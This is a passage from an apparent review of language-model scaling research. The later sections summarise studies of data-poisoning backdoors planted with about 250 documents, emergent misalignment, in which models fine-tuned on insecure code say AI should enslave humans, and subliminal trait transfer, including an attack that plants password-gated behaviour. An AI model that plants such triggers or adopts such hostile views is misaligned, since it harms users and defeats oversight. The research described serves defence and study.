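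Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the argument on GPT-3 models. On four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, more than 92% appeared under only two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a mark only if the right option is the most probable. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

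Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved while the scores stayed close to chance. But they pointed out that no one could tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise. That objection still holds, because a customer who needs correct sums can't use an answer with even one wrong digit. Developers therefore still have to forecast the strict score, which counts only fully correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that this score often depends on a quantity that changes smoothly as models grow, which forecasters can extrapolate.

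Some abilities also stay flat up to a threshold under smooth scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and school maths problems in both languages), models of every size stayed at chance until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, the team also measured the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and performance again began to improve at a threshold. The Brier score fell somewhat before that point, but a model can improve its Brier score just by guessing less confidently.

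Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Even so, a developer whose models all have losses above 2.2 cannot tell from their scores where the climb will begin or how steep it will be. The 2.2 figure applies only to this team's text and way of splitting it into tokens.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty without enough layers, no matter how it is scored. It is unknown whether many practical abilities have such a hard requirement. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether the term should still apply to an ability that jumps under a strict measure but rises smoothly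 under a finer one. For forecasting, it matters more whether scores on the finer measure can be used to predict scores on the strict one.

### Equal loss means equal ability only when the data is the same

Du and colleagues also found that models with equal losses had about the same scores on all 12 tests, even when one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was larger and trained on less. This makes the two-step method possible, because one conversion curve can work for models of every size. But all their models used the same body of training text, the same tokens and the same design.

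In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed those conditions one at a time. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, mostly from small models, and plotted each one's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to common tests. Checkpoints from one training recipe fell on a smooth curve. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the same curve.

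Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a great deal. Model size, the amount of text the model reads at once and the optimiser settings made almost no difference, and the way text was split into tokens usually made little. Even replacing the standard transformer with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way, barely moved the curve.

Models with nearly equal losses on one body of text can have different losses on tests if they were trained on different data. Two of the study's models used the Llama design with 417 million parameters, but one was trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, and the other on most of the Pile, a more varied collection. On a third body of text, a set of educational web pages, their losses were 3.29 and 3.32. On the answers to MMLU questions, the C4 model had a loss of 5.33 and the Pile model had 4.46. The C4 model did better on HellaSwag,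 a test of choosing a plausible continuation for an everyday scene, with a loss of 2.95 against 3.26. A model with a different design, Mamba, was also trained on the Pile, and its losses on both tests were within 0.05 of those of the Llama model trained on the Pile.

A model's loss therefore measures how well it has learned from a particular collection of text, and that collection largely determines which abilities the model gains as it learns. A developer who changes the data has to refit the curve relating loss to abilities. Comparing two companies' models by their loss is even riskier, since their data differs and is usually secret. Post-training can also change this relation, as Ivanov's result on reasoning models at fixed perplexity suggests.

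Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured abilities by the loss on correct answers rather than the share of questions answered correctly. One of their Mamba models closely fit its curve for a science test, even though it never did better than guessing. Two models with the same loss on a test can therefore be equally unable to pass it. Du and colleagues compared actual scores, but only for a single mixture of data.

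### How often the forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, counted how often test scores follow a predictable curve at all. (Lourie and Cho later worked on the tuning experiments with tiny models.) They took the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had used and plotted the scores on each against loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, improved along a smooth curve that someone could have extended. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

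- In inverse scaling, scores fell as the loss improved.
- In nonmonotonic scaling, scores changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- In noisy scaling, scores improved but scattered too widely for a useful fit.
- In trendless scaling, scores showed no relation to loss.
- In breakthrough scaling, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, as in the cases that Wei and colleagues collected.

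Gadre and colleagues had reported good forecasts from the same models, but they had forecast an average over many tests, which cancels much of the irregularity. Similarly, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average pass rate on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, even though performance on some individual problems fell as models grew before it rose. Developers can use such averages to predict general progress, but not to predict one dangerous ability.

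Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection, on a reading comprehension test. The RedPajama models scored better at the same loss on C4, but the C4 models scored better at the same loss on computer code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger in general to reach the same loss on code. Both comparisons are valid, but a developer who relied on only one could choose the wrong training data.

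Small differences in procedure can have similar effects. Ten of the tests also appear in a second study, where the scores on three of them followed clearly different patterns. On one common-sense test, the scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On another test, the scores showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular results may have similar causes. The 39% figure describes one set of fairly small models and does not necessarily apply to others.

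Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much better results by skipping the loss altogether. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, all with the same recipe and mostly on the same mixture of web pages, code and maths, and fitted a direct relation between compute *C* and accuracy *Q*:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, accuracy was first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. The constants *A* and α differ for each test. If α is 0.2 and a model gets 30% right, ten times the compute should raise its accuracy to about 47%, and a hundred times to about 62%.

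Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as many. Across 12 tests, the average error was about 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. In a separate comparison on the same data, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to the conversion from loss to score, which magnifies errors in the loss forecast.

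This result and the 39% can both be right, because the two studies included different tests and runs. Lourie and colleagues counted every test, including those on which the models may have been too weak to show a trend. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular tests and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. They also report that their method needs a minimum amount of compute, which varies by test. When they trained models on C4 alone, the models stayed at chance on code and maths, so there was no curve to fit.

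A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how far such forecasts can reach, using Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They had each model write many solutions to school and competition maths problems, and recorded how often at least one of *k* attempts was right. Then they ran backtests, in which they withheld the largest model's result and tried to predict it from models trained with less compute. They repeated this using sets of models trained with progressively less compute.

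On the school problems, the forecasts were reliable when at least one model in the fit used about a hundredth or more of the target model's compute. For 10,000 attempts per problem, the threshold was about a thirtieth. With only smaller models, both the forecasts and the fitted constants became unstable. Even the good forecasts had an error of about 10% in the logarithm of the pass rate, which would turn a true pass rate of 2% into a forecast of 1.4% or 3%.

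Scores also depend on how people use the model, which formulas based on compute alone leave out. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, included the amount of text in the prompt, which they varied by adding up to 511 worked examples. They fitted their formula to versions of two Llama 2 models and used it to predict the scores of five other models on arithmetic, common sense and translation. Of the 15 predictions, 13 were within 7 points of the actual score. But Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model scored 26 points higher on common sense than predicted. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this kind of failure, because Gemma's developers used different data.

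### Getting a signal from models that score zero

All these methods need small models that can do at least part of the task. On a hard test, the small models may all score close to zero, and many different curves fit such scores. When researchers fitted a standard S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on a competition maths test, the curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would get almost everything right, but it scored 12%.

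That example comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* by van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), who found a way around the problem. They give models help, measure how scores rise as the help increases, and use the pattern to predict how larger models will perform without help.

1. The researchers take a test with a worked solution for each problem and choose a kind of hint. They can show the model the beginning of the solution, or show it the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third option is to let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. The hint level *H* measures the amount of help, and at *H* = 0 the test is the original one.
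2. They test every small model at many hint levels. Models that fail the original test begin to succeed as *H* rises, and their scores rise smoothly.
3. They fit one formula to all the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; B+\frac{A-B}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

4. They set *H* to zero, put in the compute of the large model and read off its expected score on the original test.

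In this formula, *C* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, *F* is a floor for models that cannot do the task at all, and *A* and *B* are the upper and lower ends of an S-curve. The exponent adds the terms for compute and help, so an increase in help can have the same effect as an increase in compute. If β₂ were four times β₁, for example, raising *H* by 0.5 would have the same effect as raising *C* by 2, which means using a hundred times the compute. Developers can therefore test a small model with a hint in place of a larger model without one.

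The researchers checked this by plotting the combinations of compute and help that gave the same accuracy. The lines were roughly straight and parallel, as the formula requires. The fit was closest when a stronger model provided the help.

Their main test used Delphi, a public series of models trained with the same recipe at increasing scale. On GSM8K, the Delphi models score close to zero until their training compute reaches about 10²² operations. When shown half of the words of a solution, all but the very smallest scored above 7%. With help from a stronger model, the team fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and predicted the score of one trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error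 to 12 points. The new method made its prediction for a model with 1,000 times more compute than the largest model used in the fit, a range about ten times larger than the reliable range in the Pythia backtests.

The team also tried the simpler kinds of hint on harder tests, using four families of post-trained models. The median error across all the families was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. The standard curve is easy to beat here because the team focused on cases where some or all of the small models score zero, which are also the cases where developers most need help.

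The method needs correct worked solutions, or a stronger model that splits text into tokens in the same way. Worked solutions will be hard to find for problems nobody has solved. The method also needs several seeds. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original seed at each level of compute, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Delphi is the only true ladder in the study, and in every test the large model already existed. The researchers suggest that hints could also help safety teams predict dangerous abilities, but they have not tried them on safety tests.

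### Forecasting without a fixed formula

Each method so far assumes that scores follow a curve of a particular shape. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, instead trained a small neural network to learn the shapes from past training runs. They used 144 public runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets. Scores on 66 tests were recorded throughout each run, giving 9,504 histories of how a score changed.

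For each forecast, the network receives the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and how much further compute to look ahead. It also receives the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text, instead of their average. It returns a range of likely scores.

The researchers tested the network on runs it had not been trained on, using the first 20% of each run to predict the scores over the rest. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted separately to each test, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the true future loss, which a developer would have had to forecast. The network's predicted range, which should contain the true score 80% of the time, contained it 77.6% of the time.

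The gap was widest on unfamiliar models, including one with a partly different design, where the S-curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones. A version of the network that was given only the average probability also did worse. This supports the point that the average loss discards information about abilities, because two models can have the same average while one is better on easy tokens and the other on hard ones.

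However, the network needs results from the first fifth of a run before it can make a forecast, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. When Hu and colleagues used it to pick the better of two competing set-ups from early results, it was right 76.6% of the time.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining is no longer the only stage that uses a lot of compute. Developers also train models to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers to problems. OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Developers had no scaling laws for it until *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time.

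They tracked the pass rate, the average share of a model's attempts that were correct, on 1,000 maths problems held back from training. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and in practice it levels off well before that, so they fitted a curve with a ceiling:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *R*_C is the pass rate after compute *C*, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. *B* sets how sharply the curve rises. If *B* is 2, a model has made 80% of its possible gain at twice *C*_mid and about 94% at four times *C*_mid, so compute beyond that adds little.

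Recipes differ in their ceilings as well as in how fast they approach them, and the recipe with the higher ceiling may be the slower one. Suppose two recipes start from a pass rate of 20% with *B* equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway after 3,000. After 1,000 hours the faster recipe leads 35% to 30%. They draw level at 5,000 hours, and by 10,000 the slower recipe leads 51% to 47%. A developer who compared them only in short runs would pick the wrong one, but fitting the curves can show in advance that they will cross.

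Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Using larger batches and letting the model write longer answers both made learning slower at first but raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the last layer raised the ceiling by a surprising amount, from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model calculate probabilities slightly differently, and the extra precision reduces this mismatch. Other choices mainly affected speed. Training continuously on answers as they arrive, instead of waiting for a whole batch, cut idle time but barely changed the ceiling.

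These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time. Most reversals made learning less efficient but hardly changed the ceiling. The more precise numbers made little difference to the main 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one.

In the largest test, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model with ScaleRL for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the unsteady beginning, and later results followed the curve closely. For the larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of the recipe gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other, so smaller differences between recipes may be due to chance.

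These forecasts extrapolate much less far than those for pretraining. A developer must complete a third to half of a run before forecasting the rest. Khatri and colleagues did not fit a law that predicts a large model's curve from small models. The method also depends on stable training, and some recipes broke down as the runs got longer.

Most of the results concern maths problems similar to those in training, with one test on maths and code together. Scores on other tests usually rose too. In some runs with small batches, however, the pass rate on the held-back problems kept improving after scores on the other tests had stopped, so an accurate forecast of the pass rate would have overstated the model's broader improvement. The team left reinforcement learning for agents, which use tools over many steps, to later studies.

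## Experiments that change the training data

Forecasts of loss and ability work best when the training data stays the same, but developers change the data constantly because it strongly influences what a model can do. To find out what a change does, they train models with and without it and compare the results. These experiments usually show which of two collections of text makes a better general model. They also show that a model trained without text on a specialised subject mostly lacks knowledge of it. But a few hundred documents among many millions can give a model a hidden behaviour, and training on flawed code can make a model hostile in conversation.

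### What a data ablation can show

If the models in a data ablation differ by more than two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, the change in the data caused the difference. This conclusion applies only to that data change, model size, and recipe. A larger model might have learned the same thing from other documents. The order of the text also matters, because text used late in training influences the model more than text used early.

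Removing text also reduces the amount of training, which could lower a model's scores whatever the removed text was about. Researchers can repeat some of the remaining text to make up the difference, but then they are testing the effects of the removal and the repetition together.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two questions that researchers often confuse when they trace a behaviour to its data. The first is what would happen if a developer changed or reshuffled the data and trained again. The second is how much each example contributed to one finished model, given the order in which the examples appeared in training. Ablations answer the first question, which is the one that matters to a developer planning the next run. Biderman and colleagues also warn that even broad findings can depend on the seed, and that a behaviour found in one model may be missing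 from another trained on slightly different data.

### Choosing between collections of text

Developers can filter web pages for quality, remove duplicates, or mix in more code and mathematics. To choose between versions of a dataset, they often train a small model on each and pick the version whose model scores best. This works only if the versions rank in the same order when used to train larger models.

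Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often it does. They assembled 25 corpora, or bodies of training text. Some were well-known public collections, and others were variants, such as a collection with its code or its Reddit posts removed. They trained 1,050 models, covering 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each size and corpus. To save compute, they stopped the second and third seeds of the smaller models a quarter of the way through training. They ranked the corpora by the average scores of the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests, then checked how often results from smaller models correctly predicted which of two corpora was better.

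The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For about 80% of them, the ranking from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which corpus would produce the better large model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run used roughly 2% of the compute of a large one.

The team also tried eight methods of fitting scaling laws to several sizes at once and extrapolating them. None of them led to better choices than the simple ranking did for the same compute. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can never predict that one corpus will overtake another. Fitted curves can in principle predict this, but on these models they were not accurate enough for that to help.

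Many of the wrong choices probably come from noise. For some corpora, the scores of billion-parameter models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. If one corpus is better by 1 point and the standard deviation is 2 points for both, comparing one run on each would favour the worse corpus about 36% of the time. Averaging three runs on each would only reduce this to about 27%. A test therefore ranks corpora well if its scores vary little between seeds or differ a lot between corpora.

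Tests differ widely in how well small models can show which corpus is better. Tiny models were enough to rank corpora on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained billion-parameter models predicted the better corpus more reliably than guessing. Small models almost never write a correct program, so their scores on two programming tests did not show which corpus was better. When the researchers instead used the probability that the small models gave to a correct program, they picked the better corpus about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two maths tests.

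DataDecide covers models of up to a billion parameters, all trained on 100 tokens per parameter and tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Commercial developers extrapolate much further. A company that trains a large model only on the winning dataset also can't find out whether the runner-up would have been better. Magnusson and colleagues trained large models on the losing datasets too, so DataDecide is still the best evidence that small experiments on training data deserve some trust.

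### Evidence from models that already exist

Comparing models that other people have already trained costs much less than training new ones. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 public base models, released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They recorded each model's design and the makeup of its training text, and fitted a statistical model to predict scores on 12 tests. Adding these details to model size and the number of training tokens improved the predictions by 3 to 28%, depending on the test. Models whose training text was about 15 to 25% code had the best balance of performance on language and programming tasks. Models with more web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness.

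Many developers don't publish their models' training data, so Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. For models whose training data was known, the share of web text in the passages correlated strongly with its share in the training data (0.92).

This evidence is weaker than evidence from an ablation because nobody assigned the data at random. A team that added more code may also have cleaned its text better or tuned its hyperparameters more carefully, and a regression can only adjust for differences that someone recorded. The result on code is more believable because controlled experiments had already found that some code in the training text helps with certain kinds of reasoning. The link between web text and truthfulness would need its own ablation before developers could rely on it.

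### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some developers want to make a model worse at a particular task. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can retrain it, and retraining usually undid earlier safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent the model from learning dangerous material.

They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone build a weapon. To find this text, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific documents, then searched the training data for documents that contained at least two of the terms. The stronger version of the filter removed all of these, about 8% of documents. A more selective version, which the team used only in the last part of training,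 passed them to a small classifier and removed about 5% of documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The team repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

The team tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

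The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it far better than any model with a safeguard added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, the best of those added safeguards, but restored none of the knowledge to the filtered models.

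This is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low test score would be, because a little retraining usually brings out an ability that a model has but fails to show. Still, O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more. They think the main obstacle for an attacker may be getting good training text, since the WMDP documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce.

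The filter failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and showed the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about facts they had not learned in training. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up the missing information and use it. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using information in the prompt, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the information in the prompt.

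Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Maini and colleagues and, separately, Li and colleagues removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model learns precise facts from a few documents, which a filter can remove, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost any text. They did not test this directly.

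The team tested one model size on one topic with multiple-choice questions and did not train the models to act as assistants. A cleverer attack might also recover more than theirs.

### Why removing hacking data from Kimi did so little

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training before publishing the parameters. Moonshot also trained a version with that material, so the two can be compared. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, in the company's test a model must break into real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws. The version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot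 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The new training therefore raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the hacking material lowered it by fewer than 10.

The score somewhat understates the effect, because a model needs to succeed only once in three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 90.5% success rate over three attempts would mean 54% on each, and 81% would mean 43%. The removal also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed in all three attempts. Even allowing for this, the released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

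The most obvious difference from the biology experiment is when the data was removed. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Maier reports that Moonshot removed security data from two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the base model had already been trained on whatever K3's pretraining text contained about hacking.

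Hacking also depends much less on rare facts. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it and patiently test ideas has most of the skills hacking requires, and Moonshot kept the general programming tasks that teach them. Maier says the company traced the rise in hacking ability partly to security content scattered through general data, and nobody had set out to teach the model to hack.

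The test also supplied information that the training had left out. The model received the program's source code and a short hint about the flaw, much as the filtered biology models received an abstract. It is unclear whether a test that required the model to find an undisclosed flaw without help would show a larger effect.

One comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Moonshot would have to repeat the experiment with a base model that had never seen the material, or with fewer programming tasks. Both would be expensive, and using fewer programming tasks would also make the product worse.

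### A few hundred documents can be enough

Filtering removed about one document in twelve and left general ability intact, but research on data poisoning shows that small changes to training data can have large effects. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to give the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Researchers used to describe such attacks by the share of the data an attacker controlled, typically 0.1%. By that measure, large models seemed safer because they were trained on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same share.

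Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began with normal text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

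The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200 in all of these models. The backdoor appeared at about the same point in training regardless of model size. The table compares the 250 documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, with the amount an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training text.

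| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Ordinary text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so the model has few chances to learn a different response to it. Dilution matters much more for a habit that the rest of the data contradicts.

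The researchers checked that the result did not depend on gibberish. They took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model kept writing in English when the prompt contained no trigger or only a phrase that resembled it. In fine-tuning, they taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

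Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the post-training that commercial models go through, or whether a more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents. Their models were also far smaller than today's leading ones.

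Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimated a 0.13% chance that text posted in a web page's comment section would end up in a training corpus after the usual filtering. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated software can do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

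An attacker who plants a backdoor knows what it should do, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways that nothing in the training examples describes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no opinions or hostile statements. Afterwards the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to people with everyday problems. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions chosen to show the effect, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

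Their controls narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A model trained on the same flawed code also stayed well behaved when the users in the training data had asked for that code for a computer security class. The flawed code therefore had this effect only when it implied that the assistant was willing to harm an unsuspecting user, rather than help a student. The insecure-code model also differed from a model trained to accept harmful requests, because it still refused most of them.

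Training on 6,000 different examples produced much more misbehaviour than repeating 500 examples many times, even with a similar amount of training. Betley and colleagues could also hide the effect by training a model to write flawed code only after a trigger. That model gave hostile answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. The damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour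 and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models, and even the worst-affected ones usually give ordinary answers. Developers can now test for this particular problem after any fine-tuning, but before 2025 few people would have thought to test a programming model by asking for its views on humanity.

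### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait even when a reader would find no sign of it, whereas a careful reader could have seen that something was wrong with the insecure-code examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that was not simply a list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction did not have this effect.

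Misalignment spread in the same way. When the teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, the team also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers.

The effect usually vanished when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues proved a simplified version of what may happen instead. Suppose both models start with the same parameters θ₀, and learning the trait moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. The student then takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. If *J* is the matrix that describes how the outputs on that input change with the parameters, the teacher's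 outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and the student's step is

$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two movements is

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^{2} \;\ge\; 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If Δ was a training step towards the trait, the student's step also moves it towards the trait or leaves it where it was. The argument does not apply to a student that starts from different parameters, because its *J* is different. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the proof cannot be used to predict how strong the effect will be.

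Later studies suggest that subliminal learning is fragile when it happens by accident, but that someone who sets out to exploit it can make it much more robust. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, turned it into an attack that worked whichever model wrote the data and whichever model they trained on it. The attack survived all 11 defences they tried on the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They could also use it to plant behaviour that appears only after a password.

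Developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote, often earlier versions of the same model. Checking that text for bad content is still worthwhile, but these experiments show that a model with a problem can pass it on through text that looks clean. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model's internals and auditing its behaviour as well.

### Side effects nobody thought to measure

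Researchers who rank corpora or remove a body of knowledge from the training data know in advance what to measure. They can choose a suitable test, repeat it across seeds, and try to restore any removed knowledge by retraining. These experiments give firm answers within the range of models and recipes tested.

These experiments give no such assurance about the other effects of changing the data. O'Brien and colleagues looked for damage to general ability and found none, but they acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not measure. They also added false information about biological weapons to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even less useful to an attacker, but the models' scores on the weapons questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to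 guess well.

Backdoors are even harder to find, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can ask the right question and still get a normal answer. The Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned did about as well on standard tests as models fine-tuned on clean data.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps later if they save the models. Magnusson and colleagues published all of their models, with more than 30,000 checkpoints, so anyone who thinks of a new side effect can test for it in models trained on 25 different corpora without training any new ones.

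## Regularities observed while a model trains

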